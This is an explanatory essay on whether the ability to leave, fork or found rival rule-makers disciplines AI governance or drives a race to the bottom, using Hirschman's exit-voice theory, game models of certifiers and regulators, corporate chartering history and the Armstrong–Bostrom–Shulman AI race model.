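# Exit, forking and rival standards bodies as safeguards in AI governance

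## What it means to leave a set of rules and found another

AI governance is the body of laws, agreements, technical standards and company policies that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Exit means leaving an organisation, a set of rules or a jurisdiction, or refusing to join it. Some who leave create a fork by taking a copy of what the rules governed. Others set up a rule-maker of their own. Some writers on governance see the ability to leave as a check on bad rule-makers, because an authority that serves people badly will lose them. Others expect a race to the bottom, in which rule-makers weaken their rules one after another to attract or keep those they govern.

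The disagreement is much older than AI, and most of the evidence comes from software projects, digital currencies, engineering standards, auditing and company law. It matters for AI because AI rules are new and many rule-makers are writing them at once.

### The rules over an AI developer in 2026

United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* divides these rules into international, national and industry layers, which develop separately and sometimes fit together badly. The industry layer consists of policies that companies write for themselves and standards that they agree on with others.

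A company's own safety policy is the closest layer of rules and the easiest to change. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as voluntary. The policy matches dangerous abilities in a model, such as real help in making a biological weapon, to the precautions that Anthropic thinks they call for. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. Earlier versions committed the company to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic could change this by its own decision, and since version 3.0, of February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

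Standards bodies are organisations that write shared technical or safety specifications, usually by agreement among their members. The best known is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards institutes. Its standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation should manage its AI work. A company that wants to prove it meets such a standard goes to a certifier, which may be an auditor, a rating agency or a test laboratory. Nobody has to adopt an ISO standard unless a law or a customer requires it.

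State and national law is harder to ignore. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that the law leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives government bodies the power to check their claims. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The European Union's AI Act is broader and applies across the EU's single market.

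The outermost layer is international agreement. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, drew up the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first legally binding international treaty on the subject. It had 21 signatories by 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's (2026) announcement of Albania's signature. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, before it enters into force, according to eucrim, a journal of European criminal law. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists the EU's ratification of 15 May 2026 but, as of about mid-June, no date of entry into force. Even once in force, such a treaty binds states and affects companies mainly through the laws those states pass.

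How to leave a set of rules depends on the kind of rules. A company can rewrite its own policy or decline to adopt an ISO standard, but to escape a law it has to move its work, give up a market or persuade the legislature to change the law. Only a state can decline to join a treaty.

### Four moves

The simplest form of exit is to leave and take nothing. In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic over safety. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reported the researcher's view that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone, and a senior colleague publicly agreed. The resignation created no new model or rule-maker, but it moved a critic from inside Anthropic to outside. Refusing to join is the same move made earlier, as when a developer never adopts a standard that its competitors follow.

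To fork is to leave with a copy of the shared asset, whether code, a ledger or a model, and develop it separately. In 2010 many of the developers of OpenOffice.org, a free office suite, copied its code and carried on under the name LibreOffice. They didn't need permission, because free and open-source licences allow anyone to copy, alter and redistribute the code. Copyright law forbids this with proprietary software. The old name and most of the users usually stay with whichever group is larger or controls the website, so the people who fork have to win users over again. In AI the nearest thing to open code is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Anyone with a copy can keep developing it whatever the original company later decides, but customers who can use a model only through the company's servers cannot fork it.

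Founding a rival body means writing new rules and asking others to follow them. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body for AI, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Unlike someone who only leaves, a founder needs others to join, because a specification with one adherent is hardly a standard. Founding a body often accompanies a fork. The LibreOffice developers, for example, created The Document Foundation to run their version.

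The last move is to pick whichever existing rule-maker suits the mover best, without building a new one. Jurisdiction shopping means choosing the state or country whose law one likes most. The United Nations University article gives the old example of merchants who docked a few miles further along the coast, under another ruler, to avoid a king's tax. A modern example is a developer that finds one country's safety audits too burdensome and moves the work to a country with lighter requirements. Forum shopping is the same behaviour towards standards bodies, certifiers and authorities, as when a company expects one auditor to fail its product and so hires another. Where many companies behave this way, rule-makers end up in regulatory competition, competing for the companies or people they govern. The term applies whether standards rise or fall as a result.

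### Exit, voice and loyalty

Most discussion of these moves borrows its vocabulary from the economist Albert O. Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Hirschman asked what people do when a firm, organisation or state they belong to gets worse. They can exit, as a customer does by shopping elsewhere or a citizen by emigrating, or they can use voice, trying to change the organisation from inside by complaint, argument or vote. Voice carries more information, because a complaint comes with reasons and a resignation may not. Loyalty is the attachment that keeps people from leaving at once, and it can give voice time to work. Hirschman worried that easy exit may drain an organisation of the people whose complaints would have been most effective.

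### Plugs and boilers

How hard it is to leave a standard depends heavily on its purpose. Compatibility standards make things work together, such as a plug and its socket, while safety standards prevent harm, such as a boiler exploding. Standards bodies write both kinds, often by the same procedure, but users stay with each kind for very different reasons.

Compatibility standards benefit from a network effect, meaning that a product or standard becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. A single telephone is useless, but each additional one makes the others more valuable. If a manufacturer makes a plug of its own shape, the plug won't fit anyone's sockets. The manufacturer bears most of the loss, so the standard needs little policing.

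A boiler maker who uses thinner plate saves money on every boiler, but if one bursts it may kill people who never bought it or had any say in its design. Economists call this an externality, meaning a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the decision.

A little algebra shows how the two effects pull on someone who is thinking of leaving. Suppose that standard A has *n* users and costs *a* to meet, that rival standard B has *m* users and costs *b*, and that belonging to a network of a given size is worth V(*n*) or V(*m*). A company that looks only to its own interest moves from A to B when

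*a* − *b* > V(*n*) − V(*m*),

that is, when it saves more on compliance than it loses by belonging to a smaller network. For a plug the two standards cost about the same to meet, so the network decides and the larger one tends to win. For a boiler the number of other firms that follow the rule may be worth nothing to the maker. The right-hand side is then zero, and any saving at all is reason enough to go. The harm to bystanders does not appear in the inequality.

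Real cases are less clear-cut. A maker of poor boilers loses sales if buyers can tell them from sound ones, and insurers and courts can make the maker bear some of the harm. Governments can also give a safety standard a network effect. United Nations University proposes that governments recognise one another's core safety standards, and that developers carry auditable records of how they train, test and monitor their models as a condition of selling in a market. If enough large markets required the same certificate, a developer without it would lose customers in all of them, much as a maker of non-standard plugs does.

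The same article offers two precedents for international agreement on AI, the shipping container and the Basel Accords, which set minimum levels of capital for banks. The container is close to a pure compatibility standard, because a box of the wrong size fits neither the crane nor the ship, and its owner bears the loss. A bank that holds less capital than its rivals, by contrast, may earn more in good years, and others share the loss if it fails. The container's success is therefore weak evidence that countries can hold AI developers to a common safety rule. Basel is the closer comparison, but the article claims only partial alignment there.

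Anthropic relies on an externality of this kind to explain why it changed its policy. It argues that the total risk from AI depends on many developers. If one careful company paused while others went on without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen. Although the argument also serves Anthropic by justifying a looser promise, it has the same structure as the boiler-maker's.

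### Who is leaving

A safety rule restrains bound parties, such as AI developers under an incident-reporting law, in order to serve protected parties, such as users, contributors or the public. Either may leave, but their exits are likely to have different effects, because a rule-maker can win back protected parties by serving them better and bound parties by restraining them less. For example, a user who drops a chatbot over its handling of private data puts pressure on the company to handle the data properly, while a developer that leaves a state over its reporting law puts pressure on the state to ask for fewer reports.

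This is a conjecture, and there are reasons to doubt it. Bound parties sometimes leave because a rule is bad, for instance because it is very burdensome and protects nobody, and their departure may then improve the rule. When protected parties leave, the original body may lose its best-informed critics. Some people are both bound and protected, such as a contributor to an open-source project, who obeys the project's rules and also depends on them. The researcher who left Anthropic is also hard to classify, because the safety policy binds the company, while its staff carry out the policy and belong to the public it protects.

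Some parties are better able to leave than others. A customer who cancels a subscription still lives in a world where the model exists, so cancelling gives no protection against a pandemic that someone engineered with its help. United Nations University points out that large multinational firms can pay lawyers to find a path through dozens of legal regimes, while small companies often cannot. If that is right, the largest companies bound by AI rules are also the best able to leave them.

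### Three outcomes and three positions

Leaving a set of rules, or threatening to, can lead to better rules, meaning ones that protect their intended beneficiaries more effectively or at less cost. It can also lead to weaker rules. The third possibility is lasting fragmentation, in which several sets of rules persist side by side and none improves or weakens because of the others, though the duplication raises everyone's costs.

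It can be hard to tell an improvement in the rules from a weakening, because a single change may be both. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it dropped its unconditional promise on risk but began to publish detailed reports on the risks of its models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomed the reports for their transparency but noted that they still rest largely on what the company chooses to report. GovAI thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company would not follow in practice, but it feared that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Whether the rules became better or worse depends partly on what those companies do next.

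There are broadly three views of exit. The first is that the right to leave disciplines rule-makers, because those who govern badly lose the people, companies or contributors they depend on. The second is that leaving starts a race to the bottom, because the parties with most to gain from weak rules leave first and rule-makers compete to keep them. The third is that choice among rule-makers does good as long as the same minimum rules apply whichever rule-maker a company chooses.

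## The case that the right to leave disciplines rule-makers

People who see the right to leave as a safeguard argue that rule-makers have little reason to govern well if no one can leave. Hirschman gave the argument its modern form, although he had serious doubts about it. Others have applied versions of it to cities, utopian communities and democracies, and some now make a related case for AI.

### From falling quality to repair

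Hirschman's book starts with firms and organisations whose performance declines through carelessness or bad luck, in ways their managers could correct. When quality drops, some customers or members go elsewhere. The fall in revenue or membership alerts managers to the problem and, because it hurts them, gives them a motive to find the cause and fix it.

If nobody leaves, the managers get no warning, and if everyone leaves at once, the organisation collapses before anyone can repair it. Hirschman thought a mixture of alert and inert customers worked best, because the alert ones warn the managers by leaving and the inert ones keep paying while the managers fix the problem.

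The right to leave can also help those who stay. Managers take a complaint more seriously when they know the person complaining could leave, even if nobody mentions it, and a committee that has just lost two members is likely to listen more carefully to a third.

Hirschman also saw that competition could fail to have this effect. If every rival has declined in quality in the same way, disappointed customers move from one to another, each firm gains as many as it loses, and no manager notices a loss. By the same logic, companies or users who switch between AI certifiers send no signal if all the certifiers rely on the same weak test.

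### An exit-voice game

Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, turned Hirschman's scheme into a game between a government and a citizen, and changed one assumption. Hirschman treated a decline as an accident that leaders would want to correct if they knew of it. Clark and colleagues instead assume that the government harmed the citizen on purpose and gains from it. The citizen then needs to put pressure on the government, whereas information might have been enough to correct a mistake.

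Before the game starts, the government has taken a benefit worth 1 from the citizen. The citizen can leave, stay silent or complain (use voice), which lowers the citizen's payoff by *c*. If the citizen complains, the government either gives the benefit back or ignores the complaint. If it ignores the complaint, the citizen again chooses whether to leave. *E* is the citizen's payoff from leaving, where staying silent under the bad rule has a payoff of 0. *L* is what the government gains by keeping the citizen. The tree below gives the citizen's payoff first and the government's second.

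```
Citizen
├─ leaves ............................ (E, 1)
├─ stays silent ...................... (0, 1 + L)
└─ complains → Government
     ├─ gives the benefit back ....... (1 − c, L)
     └─ ignores the complaint → Citizen
          ├─ leaves .................. (E − c, 1)
          └─ stays ................... (−c, 1 + L)
```

Solving such a game starts with the last move. A citizen whose complaint has failed will leave only if *E* − *c* is greater than −*c*, so the threat to leave is credible only if *E* > 0. If *E* is zero or less, the government knows that the citizen will stay even if it ignores the complaint. It then gets 1 + *L* by ignoring the complaint and only *L* by conceding, so it ignores the complaint.

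If the threat is credible, the government gets 1 by ignoring the complaint, because the citizen then leaves, and *L* by conceding. It concedes only if *L* > 1, meaning that it would lose more from the departure than from the concession. Clark and colleagues show that a citizen needs a good alternative to have power but that this is not enough, though many writers treat a good alternative as power in itself. A government that can do without a citizen has no reason to care whether the citizen leaves.

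For someone choosing between sets of rules, the value of leaving has several parts:

*E* = *G* − *N* − *S*

*G* is the gain from living under the other rules, *N* is the network benefits lost by joining a smaller group, and *S* is the cost of switching, such as new contracts and retraining. This inequality adds a switching cost to the one from the plug and boiler examples, and *G* now includes gains other than savings on compliance.

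Suppose a group of hospitals buys only medical AI tools approved by one certifier. The certifier cuts back its testing, which saves it $100,000 a year but forces the hospitals to spend $100,000 a year on their own checks. A rival certifier still tests thoroughly, and using it would save the hospitals $90,000 of that spending. But fewer suppliers carry the rival's certificate, and the hospitals value the lost choice at $20,000 a year. Switching would cost another $30,000 a year over the life of the contract. In thousands of dollars, *E* is 90 − 20 − 30 = 40. A formal complaint would cost the hospitals $10,000, and their business is worth $250,000 to the first certifier.

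If the certifier ignores a complaint, the hospitals end up 30 ahead by leaving and 10 behind by staying, so they will leave. The certifier would therefore get 100 by ignoring the complaint and 250 by conceding, so it restores the tests. The hospitals stay and end up 90 ahead, compared with 40 if they had left at once, but their complaint succeeds only because they could have left.

If the switching cost rises to 80, perhaps because the certifier keeps the hospitals' records in a format that no rival can read, *E* falls to −10. Hospitals that complained would lose 20 in total if they then left and 10 if they stayed, so they would stay. The certifier would therefore ignore them, keeping 350 rather than the 250 it would have if it conceded. The hospitals can foresee this, so they would not complain. The result is the same for any switching cost of 70 or more, even though the certifier needs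 its customers as much as before.

The threat to leave can also fail because the hospitals' business is worth too little to the certifier. If switching again costs 30 but their business is worth only 60, the certifier prefers to keep its savings of 100 and let the hospitals go. They leave without complaining, and testing stays poor for everyone who remains.

On this account, making it easier to leave gives those who stay more influence, as long as the rule-maker needs them. Open-source licences make leaving easier, so a fork can serve as a vote of no confidence in a project's leaders.

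### Power that nobody sees

Clark and colleagues then add an earlier move, in which the government decides whether to take the benefit at all. A government that depends on a citizen with a credible threat to leave does not take the benefit, because it can foresee the result. This discipline produces no complaints or departures to observe. People who cannot leave also stay quiet, because they know complaining is useless, so a lack of protest is poor evidence either way.

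Clark and colleagues use the example of East Germany, whose communist government most observers thought stable and fairly independent of its citizens, who seldom protested. In May 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, which gave East Germans a way to leave. Crowds then filled the streets of Leipzig and East Berlin, and the government eventually opened the Berlin Wall. Clark and colleagues infer that the government had depended on its citizens all along. The timing is consistent with this, but the Soviet Union's unwillingness to send troops also made protest safer that autumn, and the two causes can't be separated using one case.

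The citizen's demand in the game need not be a good one. Clark and colleagues point out that the lost benefit might be an unfair advantage over other citizens. They note that between 1876 and 1929, Mexican governments looked after industries that relied on advanced technology and highly skilled people, who could take their skills elsewhere, while preying on the population at large. An AI developer with a good alternative can use its leverage against sound safety rules as well as foolish ones.

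### Many places to go

Charles Tiebout applied the idea of exit to government in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956). Paul Samuelson and other economists had argued that no market could reveal how much people want a public good, because each person gains by understating their demand and letting others pay. Tiebout replied that people do reveal which local services they want when they choose where to live. Families who want good schools and accept high taxes settle in different towns from people who prefer low taxes.

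Tiebout's model makes strong assumptions. People can move freely, know what every town offers and have many towns to choose from. They all live on dividends, so jobs do not limit where they live. No town's services help or harm other towns. Each town has an ideal size at which its services cost the least per resident, and towns below that size try to attract newcomers.

In the basic model, each town's mix of taxes and services is more or less fixed, so the model shows how people find a town that suits them but not that their leaving forces a badly run town to improve. The model also assumes that nothing spills over from one town to the next, which is a problem when applying it to AI. That assumption may be roughly true for a rule on how a local chatbot service handles its customers' data, but it is clearly false for an AI model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because a pathogen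 would not stay in the state whose law allowed the model's release.

*Foot Voting, Federalism, and Political Freedom* (Somin, 2014) belongs to the tradition that treats moving as a form of voting. Advocates of foot voting argue that it produces better-informed choices. A single ballot almost never decides an election, so voters have little reason to study the issues, whereas a family choosing a town gets the town it chooses. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that one person's move does not reduce anyone else's ability to move, and cites the millions of African Americans who left the segregated South. That migration is good evidence that leaving can help those who leave, but much weaker evidence that it changes the laws they leave behind, since segregation laws stayed in force for decades after the migration began.

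The philosopher Robert Nozick reached a similar arrangement from moral premises in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined that anyone could create a world by thinking of it, and that its inhabitants could do the same and leave for a world they preferred. Only worlds that no member wanted to leave would last. Nobody could exploit the others for long, because they would leave. He thought the nearest real equivalent was a minimal state in which people start and join communities with whatever internal rules they like, including very strict ones.

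Nozick also argued that people differ too much, and society is too complicated, for anyone to design the best community in advance, so it is better to try many and let people abandon the failures. He recognised that real communities interfere with one another, that learning about alternatives takes effort, and that some communities would try to keep their members from doing so. His framework therefore includes a central authority that settles disputes between communities and protects the right to leave.

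The political scientists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom studied such systems in practice. In 1961 Vincent Ostrom, Tiebout and Robert Warren used the word polycentric for a metropolitan area with many formally independent centres of decision. Reformers at the time saw these centres only as duplication and wanted to merge them. In the 1970s Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues compared police forces in several American cities and found that small and medium-sized forces generally served similar neighbourhoods at least as well as large city forces. Larger organisations did better at specialised work such as running crime laboratories.

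The advantage of small police forces is better evidence for having many rule-makers than for exit. Few residents could change their police force without moving house, and the advantage probably came more from local knowledge than from fear of losing residents. In 2010 Ostrom applied the idea of many rule-makers to climate change, arguing that cities, states and firms need not wait for a single global treaty. She also listed risks, including inconsistent policies, inadequate certification and activity moving to places with laxer rules.

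### Exit for people without a voice

Democratic theorists have tended to distrust exit, which they associate with shopping and with the better-off abandoning public services. Warren (2011), in *Voting with Your Feet*, argues that they overlook its value to people who have no effective voice. Speaking up takes education, time and organisation, and those who lack them usually say nothing. Leaving requires less of them. If they can leave, officials have a reason to ask them what they want, so exit can bring about the deliberation that democratic theorists hope for.

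Warren adds the condition that exit must be "enabled and institutionalized". Wealthy parents can already take a child out of a bad school, but poor parents need something like a voucher that carries public money to another school. The equivalent for users of AI systems might be a right to move their records and settings to a competing service, which would lower the switching cost *S* for people who cannot pay someone to move them.

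In *Exit, Voice, and Public Reason*, Vallier (2018) makes a similar argument about whole legal systems. Citizens who believe that a legal order cannot be justified to them can put pressure on it by leaving, sometimes more effectively than by deliberating. He explores federalism as a way to let them leave one legal order for another within the same country.

### Capture and error

One of the two main worries about giving a single body the power to make AI rules is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is the usual outcome. A single AI authority would be especially vulnerable because much of the expertise it needs is held by the few companies that build frontier models. If those companies captured it, there would be no other authority to turn to.

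A sole authority could also be wrong, since nobody yet knows which tests best predict how a model will behave after release. A mistaken rule would apply everywhere, and it might go unnoticed for years because there would be no other approach to compare it with.

Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) make the argument from error at length in *Network architecture for global AI policy*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman had called for an international body for advanced AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but Kerry and colleagues think that consolidation would be premature. Developers do not fully understand their own models, and were surprised by how well large language models could write computer code. The models also keep changing after release as others retrain them. Kerry and colleagues argue that no one government or body has the capacity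 to keep up. If many bodies work in parallel, a failure at one leaves the others running, and the differences between them serve as natural experiments.

Kerry and colleagues' precedent is the internet, which has no central governing body. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that manages domain names, began under US government supervision and now answers to its own community of stakeholders. Kerry and colleagues acknowledge that AI raises much broader public policy questions, and that engineers had to add security and privacy to the internet later. The precedent is also weak because internet protocols are mostly compatibility standards, which need much less policing than safety rules.

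Kerry and colleagues have in mind forums that cooperate and overlap, but the case for several rule-makers changes a good deal if companies can choose between them. Suppose each rule-maker has a probability *p* of missing a dangerous flaw in a model, and their mistakes are independent. If all *n* rule-makers must approve the model, the flaw gets through with probability *p*ⁿ. If the developer can try each in turn until one approves, the probability is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 20 per cent and there are three rule-makers, the flaw gets through 0.8 per cent of the time when all three must approve the model and 48.8 per cent of the time when the developer needs only one approval.

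In practice, rule-makers share tests and hire from the same small group of experts, so their mistakes would not be independent, and three rule-makers would give less protection than the arithmetic suggests. Requiring approval from every body also makes capture harder, because a company that needs only one approval has to win over only the weakest body.

Defenders of choice can answer that buyers also choose, and that a lax certifier's approval is worth little if hospitals refuse tools that carry its mark. This is a good answer where buyers can tell a lax certifier from a strict one and would themselves suffer from a bad product. Some proposals for licensed private regulators keep the choice but have a government check the regulators.

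### The Nigerian railway

Hirschman's best-known objection to relying on exit came from his own fieldwork. In the 1960s he studied development projects, including the Nigerian railway, which performed badly despite competition from lorries. It was losing even groundnuts, a bulky cargo that travelled some 800 miles from the north of the country to the ports and should have suited rail. According to standard economics, this competition should have pushed the managers to reform.

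Hirschman concluded that competition from lorries had made the railway less likely to reform. Its managers trusted the national treasury to cover their losses, so losing freight did them little harm. The shippers who cared most about good service, and who would have protested loudest without an alternative, had moved to the roads. Those who remained could put up with poor service for a long time.

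He saw the same pattern in state schools, where the parents who care most about quality are often the first to pay for private schooling. An organisation may even be glad to see its most demanding members go. He observed that rulers in Latin America had long encouraged their political opponents to live abroad.

One reply is that the shippers might have had no more influence if they had been unable to leave. In Clark and colleagues' game, a railway with a true monopoly can ignore complaints because its customers have nowhere else to go. East Germans had been unable to leave for decades and had mostly kept quiet.

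Critics of the game answer that it leaves out how people come to organise. If a government multiplies the price of water, many people may join a protest because they can neither do without water nor buy it elsewhere. The first signs of unrest show the government that it has gone too far, which it may not have known, and it can pull back before anyone carries out a threat. On this view, rule-makers respond best when exit is nearly free or nearly impossible. They respond worst in between, when a few alternatives draw off some complainers but do not endanger the provider. Frontier AI, with a handful of serious rule-makers, may well be in that position.

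Exit and voice can also work together, because a person who leaves can go on talking. In 1993 Hirschman revisited the case of East Germany and accepted that the departures of 1989 had moved others to demonstrate. Journalists reported the Anthropic researcher's warning along with the resignation. A safety researcher who leaves an AI company still lives with the risk from its models, and so has much more reason to speak out than the railway's shippers, who solved their problem completely by switching to lorries.

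The evidence does not establish how often easy exit weakens voice. Hirschman could not observe how the Nigerian railway would have performed without competition from lorries, so his example shows that the effect is plausible but not how large it is. Dowding, John and colleagues (2000), in *Exit, voice and loyalty*, reviewed the research that followed his book and called the results "somewhat disappointing given the perceptiveness of the original insight". They blamed the framework's apparent simplicity, since each of its three terms covers several different things. Dowding and John, in *The Three Exit, Three Voice and Loyalty Framework*, later treated moving house, switching to a private provider and switching between public providers as separate kinds of exit.

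The railway's managers could ignore the lost freight because somebody else covered the loss, which in the game means that *L* was small. The most practical reply is to accept Hirschman's account but make the rule-maker's income fall when people leave, as a school's does when its funding follows each pupil. This is harder to arrange for AI. A government regulator usually draws its budget from the legislature and loses little when a dissatisfied citizen moves away. A private certifier that lives on fees does lose income when its customers leave, but those customers are often the developers whose products it judges.

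## The case that leaving starts a race to the bottom

A government that wants the jobs and taxes developers bring has much the same reason to please them as a certifier that depends on their fees. American lawyers used this kind of incentive to argue that there was a race to the bottom in company law, decades before anyone applied the argument to AI.

### Charters for sale

An American company gets its charter, the document that creates it, from one state. That state's law governs how the company's managers must treat shareholders, even if the company does all its business elsewhere. In the 1890s New Jersey offered permissive charters at low fees, and Delaware copied the law to attract some of those companies. When Governor Woodrow Wilson tightened New Jersey's law in 1913, companies turned to Delaware.

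In his 1933 dissent in *Liggett Co. v. Lee*, a Supreme Court case about a Florida tax on chain stores, Justice Louis Brandeis described how states had dropped their limits on how large a company could grow and what business it could do. He thought legislators still believed in the limits but dropped them because a company that disliked them could get its charter elsewhere. He called the result a race "not of diligence but of laxity".

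William Cary, a law professor and former chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, revived the charge in the *Yale Law Journal* in 1974. He argued that because Delaware depended heavily on company fees, its legislature and courts favoured managers, who choose where a company is chartered, over the shareholders whom the law protects. He proposed federal minimum standards so that managers would gain less by moving a company's charter to another state.

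### Harm that investors can price

Ralph Winter, a law professor at Yale, replied in 1977 that shareholders can protect themselves by paying less for shares. Suppose a company wants to sell 10 million shares, worth $10 each under a sound law. Under a lax law, investors expect managers to divert $1 a share to themselves, so they pay only $9. The founders would then raise $10 million less, so they have good reason to choose the sound law. A state that lets managers cheat therefore loses charters, and competition improves the law.

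Winter's reply works only if investors can estimate the harm and pay less for shares before they suffer it, and if the lower price also hurts whoever chooses the state. The second condition is least certain when managers move a company years after it sold its shares, since the existing shareholders then bear the fall in price. Winter expected a low share price to attract a buyer who would replace the managers. Later estimates of Delaware's effect on company values conflict.

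His reply fails when the harm falls on people who own no shares. Suppose the lax law lets the same company skip a safety test, which saves it $5 million and causes $50 million of expected harm to such people. Investors, who paid less for the shares when the law allowed cheating, will now pay about 50 cents more per share because the company skipped the test.

Courts could make the company pay damages for the harm it causes, and investors would then price in that risk, but only up to a limit, because shareholders can lose no more than they invested. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous abilities in its models, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Few companies could pay for that, so share prices would leave out much of the harm.

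### The regulators' dilemma

In 1989 the political scientist Ethan Kapstein described a "regulator's dilemma" among bank supervisors, who wanted safe banks but feared that strict rules would handicap their own country's banks abroad. A similar dilemma could arise for AI. In a simple game, two countries, A and B, each host one developer, worth 4 to its host in jobs and taxes, and each country chooses strict or lax rules. If their rules differ, both developers settle in the lax country. A developer does no damage under strict rules and damage of 5 under lax ones, which is more than it is worth to its host.

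Suppose that all the damage falls on the country that hosts the developer. Each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B strict | B lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A strict** | 4, 4 | 0, −2 |
| **A lax** | −2, 0 | −1, −1 |

If A is strict, B gets 4 by being strict and −2 by being lax. If A is lax, B gets 0 by being strict and −1 by being lax. Strict rules are better for B whatever A does, and the same holds for A, so there is no race.

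Now suppose the host bears only a fifth of the damage and the other country bears the rest, as might happen with a pathogen.

| | B strict | B lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A strict** | 4, 4 | −8, 6 |
| **A lax** | 6, −8 | −1, −1 |

If A is strict, B now does better with lax rules, getting 6 instead of 4. If A is lax and B is strict, B loses its developer and is still exposed to the damage from both developers, so it gets −8 instead of −1. Each country does better with lax rules whatever the other does, so both end up with −1, when strict rules in both countries would have given them 4 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

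With these numbers, the prisoner's dilemma arises whenever the host bears less than 40 per cent of the damage. Between 40 and 90 per cent, each country does best by copying the other. In that range, a treaty would need little enforcement, because neither country gains by breaking it while the other keeps it.

The two countries would have no reason to sign a treaty if all the damage fell on people outside both. Each would get 4 whether both were strict or both were lax, and 8 if it alone were lax. The people a treaty would protect have no vote in either country.

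The game assumes that developers can escape a rule by moving. A law like the EU's AI Act, which applies to everyone who sells in a large market, is harder to escape. The political scientist Daniel Drezner has also objected that race-to-the-bottom arguments treat governments as if they listened only to business, not to voters.

### Racing to build AI first

Developers can put the same pressure on one another without government involvement. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

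A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The variable *µ* measures how much skill matters relative to risk-taking, so when *µ* is large, a team gains little by cutting safety.

Suppose that no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting an equally careful rival win. The cut also makes a disaster more likely, but this matters only if the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in *n* if there are *n* teams. The cost is therefore *ε*/*n*. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

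*s* = *µ* / (*en*),

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

More teams mean more danger under this formula. As *n* grows, each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose from its own carelessness, while the gain from cutting safety stays the same. If *e* is 1 and *µ* is 2, two teams each choose complete safety, but three teams each choose a safety level of two-thirds, which leaves a one-in-three chance of disaster.

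Knowing their own capabilities can lead teams to take more risk. For example, two teams might have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, again with *e* at 1 and *µ* at 2. If neither knows any capability, both choose complete safety, the stronger team wins and there is no disaster. If each knows only its own capability, each chooses a safety level of half that capability, so the stronger team wins with a safety level of 0.75 and a 25 per cent chance of disaster.

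If each team knows both teams' capabilities, the weaker team knows it will win if it sets its safety more than 0.3 below the leader's. Losing is worth nothing to it, so it is willing to cut safety almost to zero. The leader can stay ahead only by lowering its own safety to 0.3, which makes the chance of disaster 70 per cent. The stronger team wins in all three cases, so the safety cuts increase the danger without changing the winner.

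Averaged over all possible capabilities, with the same *e* and *µ*, the chance of disaster is:

| Teams | No one knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When every team knows every other team's capabilities, extra teams raise the risk of disaster because they narrow the gap between the best two. Extra teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capabilities and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams then take risks and the best of many teams is seldom weak. For example, if *µ* is 4 and *e* is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent.

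Less enmity always lowers the risk. With three teams and *µ* at 2, halving enmity to 0.5 reduces the three figures from 33, 50 and 53 per cent to 0, 25 and 32. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust and merging teams. Leaving a careless AI company to found a careful one conflicts with the second recommendation, because it adds a team to the race.

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, is the obvious example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that a race to the bottom is "very real" but argues that a careful company can start a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and writes that those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice. This is the case for exit again, applied to the loss of employees.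 The race model cannot test it because its teams have no employees or customers to lose. Amodei concedes that a leading company does more to raise other companies' standards but also speeds up the whole field.

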